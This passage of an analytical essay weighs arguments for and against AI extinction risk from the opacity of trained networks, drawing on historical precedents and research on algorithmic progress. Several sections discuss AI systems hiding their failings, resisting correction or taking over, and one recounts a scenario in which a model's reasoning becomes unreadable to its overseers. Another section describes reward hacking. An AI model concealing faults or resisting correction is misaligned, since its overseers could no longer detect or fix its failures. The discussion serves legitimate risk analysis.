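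One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that much of the argument has to rest on logic, because there are good reasons to expect the relevant behaviour only from very capable systems. Another said that the word "alien" was a distraction. A single human with that much power would also be dangerous, this reader argued, because nobody else would fully share that person's preferences. This second reply fixes the argument by claiming less, though other readers objected that Yudkowsky and Soares do rely on the claim about alien preferences.

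A third reader denied that MIRI deserves credit for foreseeing the failures of today's models, and gave an example from 1998. Researchers had trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding toward a goal, but had not penalised it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, and collected the reward again on each lap. So researchers knew before MIRI existed that a system trained on a score may learn something other than what its makers wanted. Such cases support step 5 of the argument from opacity, but they do little to show whether to expect extinction or a long series of repairs, because people on both sides predicted them.

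Yudkowsky's general answer is that the end of a process is sometimes easier to predict than its stages. That is true of an ice cube in a warm room, but people can be sure it will melt because they have watched ice melt many times and have a tested theory of why it does.

The theory that developers will keep repairing AI faster than it can do serious damage also makes no distinctive prediction about today's systems, and it could be decisively tested only once some system was able to resist repair. So the falsifiability objection weakens confident forecasts more than it weakens worry. MIRI's risk estimate of more than 90% needs a theory with a record of successful predictions, and MIRI doesn't have one. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has claimed much less. S.K. argues that even a 20% chance of genocide would be a reason not to build the system yet.

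Barnett and colleagues also criticise the reasoning behind the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, as in the example of the human taste for sugar. Barnett and colleagues say the comparison fails because evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight. They think training is more like an upbringing. Someone raised in a culture that considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

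One of the forum's readers replied that developers set all those weights only through a simple measure of error and a fixed update rule, both short enough to fit in a strand of DNA. Adjusting billions of numbers separately doesn't give a person control over what each one is for. S.K. counters the comparison with upbringing by pointing out that many people have had extramarital sex despite growing up in cultures that condemned it. People don't always act on the rules they absorb, and safety depends on how a system acts. Even so, Barnett and colleagues have identified a real difference between training and evolution. It is a reason to expect trained systems to stay closer to their training than animals stay to reproductive success, although we can't infer from it how close they will stay.

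### Something unusually easy to experiment on

An experimenter can easily copy a network, change one thing in the copy, give both the same input and compare the results. A doctor can't make this comparison, because no patient can be seen on the same day both with and without a drug, which is one reason medicine needs large trials. Researchers can also use saved versions, like those that came with K2-Horizon, to return to an earlier point in training and continue from there on different text. Nguyen adds that mathematics and code specify a network completely, while a physicist's equations are only a model of the material under study.

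David Chapman, who worked in AI research in the 1980s, thinks researchers waste this advantage. In Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* he writes that AI allows perfectly repeatable experiments under perfectly controlled conditions, but papers seldom contain a hypothesis. Typically they report what percentage of answers a certain kind of network got right on a certain kind of task. He compares this to recording that today's squid is bigger than the last one. To learn why a network succeeded, researchers would have to vary both the program and the task systematically until they found the factor responsible. For the model that adds 36 and 59, they might predict that if it has learned to carry digits, it should do about as well on long sums as on short ones, and then check.

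Chapman bases his warning on the field he worked in early in his career. From the 1950s to the 1980s, AI researchers wrote programs that seemed to explain how people reason, but for decades they did not test those explanations rigorously. When they did, nearly all of them proved false, and the research programme collapsed around 1990. He suspects that much of what the field now believes is false too. If Barnett and colleagues are right to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares for not testing their theory, the same standard counts against much of the research that AI companies rely on.

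Chapman answers "Who knows?" to the question of how long it will be until a superintelligent AI takes people's jobs, makes everyone rich or kills them all. That uncertainty rules out both confident reassurance and confident predictions of doom. He criticizes the extinction forecast but still thinks AI is dangerous. His later book, *Better without AI*, is mainly about the damage that present and near-future systems could do without being superintelligent. He proposes doing the missing experiments to remedy the ignorance.

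Networks are also less convenient to study than Chapman suggests. *An Addendum to Alchemy* mentions cases in which gradient descent reached a dramatically different solution just because the computer added up numbers in a different order. Nguyen reports that two programs that implement the same learning method can perform quite differently, and that researchers often change their conclusions about which design is best when they widen the range of settings. Hardly anyone can afford to repeat the largest training runs.

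Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of rigour in a field: conceptual (clear terms), epistemic (tested scientific knowledge) and operational (reliable performance in use). He thinks modern AI has put operational rigour first, and that this helps explain both its rapid progress and its lasting uncertainties. A technology can have operational rigour long before anyone has the epistemic kind. Newcomen's engine, one of LeCun's precedents, pumped water reliably for decades before thermodynamics existed. But its owners ran it in mines, where it kept doing much the same job. Nguyen finds that most of what researchers can predict about deep learning likewise applies only in settings close to those they have studied, unlike the law of gravity, which applies both to objects on the ground and to the Moon's orbit.

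### Where trial and error was safe, and where it wasn't

Trial and error served people well with steam boilers and chloroform because the harm stayed limited, somebody noticed it, and people could change or give up whatever had caused it. When a boiler burst, everyone nearby knew at once what had failed. The steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi in April 1865 and killed more than a thousand people, but the explosion did not spread to other boats. Engineers could make the next boiler stronger, and governments could send inspectors. Surgeons learned the dangers of chloroform in much the same way. Hannah Greener, who was fifteen, died within minutes of inhaling it in January 1848, before an operation on her toenail, and doctors had a good idea of what had killed her.

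Thalidomide met the second of those conditions much too late. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in October 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It seemed remarkably safe because even a large overdose seldom killed. The worst damage appeared in babies, months after their mothers took the drug, and a doctor who saw one child with malformed limbs had little reason to suspect a sedative. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz had connected it with the defects. By the usual estimate, it harmed about 10,000 children.

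Preventing harm from thalidomide didn't require understanding how the drug worked. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve it because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate, though she had no theory of what it does to an embryo. Nobody identified the protein responsible until 2010. By then American doctors had been prescribing thalidomide again for over a decade, for a complication of leprosy, under strict rules against use in pregnancy. An official with the power to refuse approval prevented harm at first, and knowledge of what the drug did prevented it later. This fits Scherer's view that society can live with opaque products if somebody tests them properly. It also shows that ordinary use can be a very poor test.

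Even aspirin, one of the critics' best examples, had a hidden danger. Doctors had been giving it to feverish children for some eighty years before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, an often fatal illness. The illness was too rare for any one doctor to notice the link.

In all these cases the failure went unseen by accident, whereas the failure of a secret code is hidden on purpose. Windows on Theory likens cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy, a useful comparison here because people who break a code have every reason to keep quiet. German forces relied on the Enigma machine throughout the Second World War while British codebreakers read many of their messages and took care not to reveal this. To the Germans, each month without an obvious leak looked like further evidence that the machine was secure. Of these precedents, Enigma is the closest to what defenders of the argument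 from opacity fear.

### Whether AI allows a second try

Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that people made boilers and aeroplanes safer by trial and error. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they say that the greatest difficulty is "the gap between before and after". Engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to resist correction, and the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to resist. On this account, AI would meet none of the conditions that made earlier trial and error safe. The harm would have no limit, a system that expected correction would have a reason to hide its failings, and nobody could withdraw it, because unlike a drug such as aspirin, it would resist.

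Barnett and colleagues ask why there should be a sharp gap. They imagine people using genetic engineering to make each generation of children a little cleverer. The descendants might eventually be able to overpower everyone else, but society would have had many chances to notice problems and adjust. They think AI will pass through a similar middle stage, when it would be like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They also point to the record from GPT-1 to GPT-5. OpenAI never found a general way to control its models, but it released them, saw what went wrong and patched it, and each generation followed instructions better.

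The dispute about the gap is partly about speed, and Yudkowsky and Soares reply that speed matters little. They write that someone who tried to enslave young dragons would end up roasted whether the dragons grew quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. S.K. also relies on fiction, citing *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. In it, a company improves its models step by step and fails to notice when one goes wrong, because that model no longer reasons in words people can read. The story shows that gradual progress could end in disaster, but it is not evidence that it will.

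The Microsoft example is better than either story, but it also raises a problem for the people who use it. Governments can restrain Microsoft partly because they can find out what it is doing. Prosecutors can demand its emails and question its staff under oath, and a troubled employee can go to a newspaper. But people can copy every weight in a trained network and still be unable to find a plan in them. A long middle stage gives people more chances to correct a system, but only if they can tell that it needs correcting, which is harder when the system is opaque.

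On the other side, the defenders have not shown that failures in AI are hidden. People noticed all six bad behaviours on Yudkowsky and Soares's list, and companies responded to at least some of them, which looks more like the history of boilers than like Enigma. But a list of known failures can't include unnoticed ones. The precedents rebut the claim that using something without understanding it is reckless in itself. They can't settle whether people would notice a more capable system's failures in time, because none of the older technologies could have had a reason to conceal theirs.

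## The reply from the limits of extrapolation

A critic could give up all those historical precedents and still reject the argument from opacity. "Nobody knows how it works" is a statement about people's knowledge, and it leaves open how powerful or dangerous the machine is. A driver who has never looked under the bonnet is in no more danger than a mechanic would be in the same car. It would be odd if ignorance alone could show that AI will become superintelligent or kill everyone.

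The comparison slightly overstates the critics' case. A mechanic who understands the car can find a fault before it hurts anyone, but nobody can do that reliably for a transformer, so a lack of understanding shared by everyone can make harm more likely. Even so, as Grace and colleagues concede, a risk can be unusually high without being a risk to humanity. Suppose systems that nobody understands go wrong ten times as often as other systems. An opaque spam filter would then lose ten times as many emails as a transparent one and still not endanger a life. If a transparent system had a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, an opaque one would have a one in a hundred million chance. Opacity can at most multiply a risk, so estimating the original risk requires evidence about what the system can do and what it aims at.

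### Predicting discoveries

People who forecast superintelligence extrapolate from systems they have observed to systems nobody has built. Karl Popper gave a general reason to distrust such long forecasts. He argued that people cannot predict the course of history because the growth of knowledge influences it, and they cannot rationally predict what they will come to know. Mises Wire identifies the claim about future knowledge as the key step. The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, defended that claim in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker. He said that anyone who could predict the content of a discovery would already have made it.

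His example is a forecaster in 1900 who tries to predict how people will produce energy. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, so the forecaster leaves out nuclear power. If someone magically told him about it, he might predict that reactors would replace fossil fuels by mid-century and that carbon dioxide would never build up in the air. He would be wrong again, because he could not know that an environmental movement would turn people against reactors.

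Deutsch accepts some forecasts, such as the odds of a collision with an asteroid from the asteroid belt, because astronomers can calculate them from a good theory. He says nobody knows the odds for an object from farther out, and he rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe, from all causes, within a hundred years. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Walker asked about "p(doom)", a person's own estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and Deutsch replied that such a number describes "the content of the other person's brain". The psychologist Steven Pinker was more charitable, pointing to research in which forecasters who put numbers on their beliefs, and adjusted them as news came in, regularly beat newspaper pundits. But he allowed that in cases of "spectacular ignorance" people may just be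 picking numbers at random. Forecasters earn such records on questions that soon get an answer, such as elections, and nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction.

Popper's argument works well against dates and detailed storylines, but less well against a forecast that doesn't specify how the outcome will come about. Deutsch admires *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, a book from around 1970 in which Andrei Amalrik explained why the Soviet system could not last. Amalrik expected a war with China to bring it down, so when it collapsed in 1991, he was roughly right about the outcome and wrong about how it would happen. New knowledge affected Soviet history too, yet Deutsch still counts this as a prediction because Amalrik had a good explanation. By that standard, people should judge MIRI's account of how AI could end in disaster by the quality of its explanation, and can't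 dismiss it just because it concerns the future.

The argument also undercuts reassurance, because if nobody can predict discoveries, nobody can predict that researchers will discover how to control a very capable system before they need to. Deutsch is an optimist because he thinks people with the right knowledge can solve any problem that the laws of nature allow them to solve. *Wizards and prophets of AI* replies that someone who believes this should worry more about a non-human thing that gains the same ability.

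### Cegłowski's warning about clever arguments

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave the best-known sceptical talk on the subject in Zagreb in October 2016. The text is Idle Words' *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still recommended it.

Cegłowski begins in 1945, when physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and helium and release energy, but the physicists calculated, with a margin of safety, that the reaction could not sustain itself. Cegłowski says they could trust the result because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood.

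Cegłowski argues against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of an AI that improves itself, gets better at improving itself, and soon far exceeds its makers. He readily accepts some of the premises, such as that brains are ordinary matter and that much faster computers are possible. But he doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep raising. He also doubts that a brilliant machine would want to improve itself, and cites as evidence a former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who mostly lay around playing *World of Warcraft*.

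He also uses opacity as an argument against runaway self-improvement. Trained networks are "fairly opaque", he says, so a machine would find no obvious place to adjust itself to become smarter, short of retraining on even more data. A system may be no better than people at understanding its own weights. This is a real obstacle to one kind of runaway improvement, but companies can retrain on more data, and MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) describes other ways round it. A system could find a faster way to do the same arithmetic, or acquire more hardware, without understanding its weights.

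MIRI accepts that an AI could have limited ambitions, like the roommate, but argues that somebody has to work out how to build such an AI, because it is easier to specify "as much as possible" than "enough". The roommate's example shows that a very clever mind can be idle, but not that the next one will be. Most of Cegłowski's other objections are similar. They identify ways the forecast could fail, which is a good reason not to be sure of it.

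Cegłowski also gives reasons for doubt that don't depend on the reasoning behind AI risk. He imagines visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Even if they win every argument, he says, their robes, their remote compound and their habit of speaking in unison are grounds for thinking they belong to a cult. He thinks belief in AI risk resembles a religion, with a god, an apocalypse and a need for money. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, adds that earlier prophets of doom have a poor record. In 1963, for example, Bertrand Russell, thinking of nuclear war, put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century.

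A record of failed forecasts is a fair reason to start out sceptical. But Russell's odds left a 25% chance of survival, so the fact that people survived counts against his estimate without refuting it. Nobody would be left to record a correct forecast of human extinction, so a record of such forecasts could contain only failures. MIRI replies that many people wrongly believed they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. To get such bets right, people have to examine the engineering. The Los Alamos physicists, who also faced an outlandish fear, did this and answered it with a calculation. AI researchers have no comparable theory to calculate with, which makes the example a difficulty for Cegłowski.

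### Cowen, Alexander and the alien starship

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen writes that nobody who saw the first printing presses had any real idea what they would bring. He considers AI similarly unpredictable and recommends "radical agnosticism", by which he means that every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also thinks that long arguments about AI make people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated future would hold together. Cowen supports research on making AI do what people intend, and has funded some, but he still concludes that we "should take the plunge."

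The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody has any idea how things will go, they will go fine. He asks the reader to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would know almost nothing about what it would do, and few would find that reassuring. He then tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work.

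Perhaps Cowen means that hardly anything kills humanity, so the chance should stay very low until someone gives strong evidence for raising it. Alexander answers that the result depends on what one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But he says a more intelligent human species has replaced an earlier one about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. He doesn't endorse either figure. Deutsch draws a different lesson from much the same evidence. He told Walker that several human species could create explanations, that all but ours died out, and that a little more knowledge would have saved the others. People can therefore cite the extinct species as a reason not to build a cleverer successor or as a reason to hurry.

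Perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of many possible futures. In Alexander's starship example, the aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or customers for our uranium. If he listed a hundred possibilities and only one was fatal, that would not make the risk 1%, because the possibilities need not be equally likely. Extinction also includes many different futures. If there were a thousand equally likely futures and 200 ended in extinction, the risk would be 20%, even though each future had only a 0.1% chance.

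The last way to read the reply is that a danger nobody has proved should count as zero. Alexander compares this to the early days of the coronavirus, when doctors said there was no evidence that it spread between people. The evidence was missing because nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander's advice is less convincing than his criticism. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That rule gives 50% each to "AI will kill everyone", "AI will bring a golden age" and "AI will change very little", for a total of 150%, although at most one of them can be true. His own estimate of the risk is 33%, and his only support for it here is that he has thought about the question a lot.

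Cowen has a better argument, which doesn't depend on things turning out fine. He imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. People will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and with AI they may at least benefit from it. This is a serious point against anyone who treats a halt as the safe choice, but two uncertain courses can still carry very different risks. Cowen also relies on forecasts that his agnosticism should rule out, including that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad and that no international agreement is possible.

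People also have options besides plunging ahead or stopping. Aschenbrenner, in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, compares the two loudest camps to those who wanted permanent lockdown during the pandemic and those who wanted to let the virus spread. He proposes a crash programme of safety research, modelled on the one that produced the vaccines. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, asks people who worry about AI for a more convincing case. That is a fair request, and Alexander's starship example doesn't meet it, because it only rebuts a bad reason for calm.

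### An illustration with a bell curve

Some people go further and say that the less anyone knows, the more everyone should worry. A made-up example shows when that is true. Suppose the harm from some technology follows a bell curve, and catastrophe begins 3 units above the average. The standard deviation measures the curve's spread, so someone who knows less should use a larger one. The table's middle column gives the chance of catastrophe in this case, and the last column gives it for a pessimist whose average lies 3 units beyond the threshold.

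| Standard deviation | Average 3 units below catastrophe | Average 3 units beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 99.87% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 77.3% |

Doubling the spread from 1 to 2 multiplies the optimist's risk by about fifty, even though his average stays the same. It is therefore a mistake to argue that the risk is tiny because we know very little. But the same doubling makes the pessimist less sure of doom. On this curve, greater uncertainty moves both estimates toward 50%, and it can never raise the optimist's above that.

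Every figure in the table also depends on the threshold and the shape of the curve. If the threshold is 6 units instead of 3, a standard deviation of 2 gives 0.13% again. With the threshold at 3 and a standard deviation of 1, a flat distribution gives no chance of catastrophe, because it ends 1.73 units from the average. A curve with much fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same spread) gives about 0.7%. Choosing among these thresholds and curves requires some knowledge of the technology.

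### The collider and the cosmic rays

Physicists have faced a similar dispute. Before and after the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, began running in 2008, some people feared that its collisions might create a tiny black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert everything it touched. Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, discusses a later critic, the poet Peter Reynosa, who warned of dangers that physicists had not thought of. Crease, a philosopher, calls this argument a fallacy because it treats a lack of evidence as a reason to act as though there were evidence. He parodies it by saying that someone could invent a theory of insanity that gives poetry a non-zero chance of driving people to mass murder, but that this would be no reason to ban poets.

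Physicists also had evidence that didn't depend on knowing every possible danger. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than the collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, the Earth should not still exist. Sceptics pointed out that debris from a cosmic-ray collision usually flies off into space, whereas debris from a collider might come to rest inside the Earth. Physicists replied that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop the debris and have survived. The survival of these stars also answers the worry that the Earth's survival proves little because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had been lucky.

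There is no evidence as good for AI. Chess programs have been far better than any human for years without hurting anyone, but they can act only on a chessboard. Everyday experience with language models is evidence only about models of that strength, much as running a collider at low power is evidence only about low power. The closest natural experiment with greater intelligence is the rise of humans, which went badly for many other large animals. That is also a poor guide, since early humans weren't trained to help other animals the way language models are trained to help people.

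The lack of this reassuring evidence does not show that AI is dangerous, but it does mean that people cannot dismiss the fear about AI as quickly as they could the fear about the collider. Crease would object that a probability without established frequencies is "fictive" and that it would be folly to act on it. That rule is too strict for anything new. The Los Alamos physicists were right to check for danger even though they had no record of earlier atomic bombs.

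### What ignorance justifies

Crease's poets show why the bare possibility of a disaster can't be enough to justify a precaution. If it were, anyone could justify any precaution by inventing a large enough disaster. Deutsch describes how this happens with AI. A person who admits to a one-in-a-million chance of doom is told that the end of civilisation is infinitely bad, so any sacrifice is justified to prevent it. The same reasoning would justify rushing to build AI, since a delay might, for all anyone knows, leave people without the cure for some future plague.

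People need some reason besides ignorance to think the bad outcome is possible. For AI there is at least a modest one. Systems trained to maximize a score have repeatedly learned to do something other than what their makers wanted, like the simulated cyclist that rode in circles, and companies are trying to make such systems more capable. This doesn't make a catastrophe likely, but it does distinguish AI from poetry. It also makes ignorance about the rest a reason for caution, because people can't assume that the unknown part will be harmless.

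Douthat observes that people usually restrain a technology only when they know what they are afraid of, and that the nuclear test-ban treaties came after Hiroshima. But in 1974 leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA before anyone had come to harm, and scientists resumed them under safety rules. The biologists worried specifically that altered bacteria might spread disease, and the pause was short and easy to reverse.

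How much caution is reasonable depends on what is at stake and what people give up by being cautious. MIRI argues that people lose very little by starting early if the dangers of AI prove easy to avert, but lose a great deal by starting late if they prove difficult. This is a good argument for research and careful testing, whose burdens are small compared with the possible harm, but a much weaker one for an indefinite worldwide halt, which would also delay whatever good the technology might do. To justify a halt, its supporters need evidence that AI systems will become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and that people will be unable to stop them.

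## Can trial and error produce a far more capable system?

The case that AI will become that powerful rests on step 4 of the argument from opacity, which claims that trial and error will make AI systems more capable than the best humans before anyone understands them. Trial and error can improve a machine that nobody understands. It requires a score for comparing versions, a supply of different versions, and enough computing power to try them. A theory would help people choose better versions to try, but they can improve the machine without one by keeping whatever scores best.

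Small gains can also compound. Suppose engineers test 1,000 changes to a network, only one in fifty helps, and each useful change makes training 5% more efficient. If the 20 successes don't interfere with each other, together they make training about 2.65 times as efficient (1.05²⁰), and the engineers may not know why any of them worked.

### Eight layers and one score

SwiGLU, the component that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, came out of a search like this. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared eight versions of the transformer's feed-forward part. The standard version starts by multiplying the vector by one matrix. Five of his versions instead send the vector through two matrices side by side and multiply the two results entry by entry. In SwiGLU, the calculation is:

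FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

The symbol ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and Swish(z) is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so Swish(xW) works as a gate that scales each entry of xV up or down. If an entry of xW is 2 and the matching entry of xV is 3, Swish turns the 2 into 1.76 and the product is 5.28. If the entry of xW is −2 instead, Swish gives −0.24 and the product is −0.72.

Shazeer made the gated layers narrower so that every version had the same number of weights and used the same amount of computation. He then measured each version's loss on text it had not seen. The loss was 1.677 for the standard layer and 1.636 for SwiGLU, so SwiGLU gave the correct token about 4% more probability on average. All five gated versions beat all three ungated ones. Shazeer did not explain why, and jokingly credited divine benevolence.

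*Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) describes SwiGLU as the most widely used of these variants in recent language models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the reasons for their success "poorly understood" and looks for an explanation in how they affect training. But Shazeer was adapting gates, which other researchers had already used successfully in older networks, rather than trying things at random.

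Many other ideas failed. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many variants on the same tasks, and several did worse than the plain transformer, including the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had produced two years earlier. Another of Shazeer's layers, ReGLU, improved the loss from 1.865 to 1.832 but lowered the score on a set of factual questions from 24.60 to 21.96. An engineer selecting on loss would have kept it despite the worse factual answers. Trial and error improves what the chosen score measures, but anything else may get better or worse.

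### The precedent of evolution

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a theory to guide it. It had a score (surviving offspring), variation (mutation and the mixing of genes) and an enormous number of trials. Hans Moravec, David Chalmers and others have inferred that engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce intelligence too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine two versions of this inference in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*

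The first version is to rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons at any time. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, at 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, would take about 10³⁷ operations per second. Their own range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the model of a neuron is. The fastest supercomputer of the time could do 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would barely reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could reduce the computation by skipping a lot of what evolution did, such as developing immune systems, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom say it might be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵.

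The second version claims only that intelligence can't be very hard to find if a process without foresight found it. But Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky. Even if intelligence evolved on just one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who wondered about this would live on one of those planets. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

How much it weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Someone learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she reasons as though she were picked at random from everyone who exists. She was certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance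 if it landed tails, so she should favour heads by 100 to 1. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence is also evidence for tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. This cancels the first effect and leaves even odds.

The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers. The Self-Sampling Assumption alone doesn't favour that view, because every observer finds that evolution produced intelligence, however unlikely that was. Anyone who relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption therefore needs evidence that this selection effect doesn't guarantee, such as the intelligence of octopuses. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet the last ancestor they share with people was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Their intelligence evolved separately from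 ours, and we could have existed as observers without it. Octopuses don't show how easily nervous systems originate, however, because those evolved only once. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution without destroying it.

Language models have since made part of this dispute less important, because their makers could train them on text that intelligent people had already written instead of simulating evolution. But evolution is a precedent only for human-level intelligence, and step 4 needs more than that. Go programs surpassed the best humans through trial and error, but they had a perfect score to learn from because every game has a winner. Nobody has a comparable score for running a company or doing original science.

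### Pope's objection

Yudkowsky also uses evolution to argue that trained systems will acquire aims their makers did not intend. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who estimated the chance of doom at around 5%, disputes this argument in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Like Barnett and colleagues, he objects that gradient descent shapes a system much more directly than evolution shaped people. He compares evolution to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by changing only the shape of its body before take-off. He adds that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them value it, but an AI trained on human writing will have a concept of human values.

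Pope explains the taste for ice cream in the same way. People evolved brain circuits that reward eating sugar and fat, and each helping of ice cream activates those circuits and strengthens the preference. He concludes that developers shouldn't reward AI systems for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often don't know the exact shape of the reward functions they use.

That is a major admission, because training that scores only outcomes rewards any method that works, including bad ones. A system could also understand human values without adopting them, as a swindler can understand honesty without being honest. Pope gives good reasons not to use evolution to predict what an AI will want, but they don't show that training will give it the right aims.

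Pope's account supports Yudkowsky on capability. Pope thinks evolution and AI researchers arrived at much the same way of learning, mostly by prediction with a little reward. If two searches with so little theory behind them found the same method, it probably wasn't hard to find. Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, agrees that the solutions are similar, but infers that an undiscovered design many times more efficient is now unlikely. That is a reason to doubt that better software will produce a sudden leap, but a company could still get a much more capable system by building a bigger version of the design it has.

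### Big jumps or small steps

Pope and Cannell both described progress in AI as smooth. Pope listed eleven alarming-sounding methods that researchers had already tried, including networks that edit their own weights. He wrote that mostly "these don't work very well", meaning that ordinary training had usually beaten them.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which discoveries had mattered. They started from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods had made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Then they removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains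 came to a factor of 21.7, but the improvements overlapped and their combined gain was only a factor of 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain in changes that help more at larger scale. The biggest was the switch to transformers from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. In their experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributes a factor of 3.7, and all the changes whose value doesn't depend on scale contribute a combined 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the switch to transformers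 accounts for 72% of the total and the better balance for another 16%.

These shares depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and the largest K2-Horizon model has about 13,000 times as many. Researchers have studied how to scale up transformers more carefully than LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and the study stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important.

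Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in methods has been "more punctuated than smooth", with long periods of refinement between rare design changes. Pope and Cannell could still have seen smooth progress from outside, because the computing power used for notable models grew steadily, about 4.1-fold a year. SwiGLU is a typical product of trial and error, but tweaks like it account for little of the total progress.

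This finding gives Yudkowsky and Soares some support for expecting surprises. A change that becomes more valuable with scale can look unremarkable in a small test, and a company might discover its full effect only in a very large training run. But the finding also makes it less likely that clever code alone would produce a leap in capability. If the biggest gains appear only with more computing power, a shortage of chips or electricity would also slow the discovery of better methods.

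### When AI runs the search

AI systems have begun to do some of the trial and error themselves. In AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same method to coding agents that rewrite their own code, although its designers kept parts of the search process fixed.

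Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not working fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

The method makes the figure hard to interpret. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, and Claude models then investigated how staff carried them out and rated the degree of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI judge AI's work. The figure can also rise steeply after a modest improvement if many tasks were just below the threshold for "leads".

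The share also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude also helps with much of the rest, so the speed-up could be larger, but people still have to check the results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

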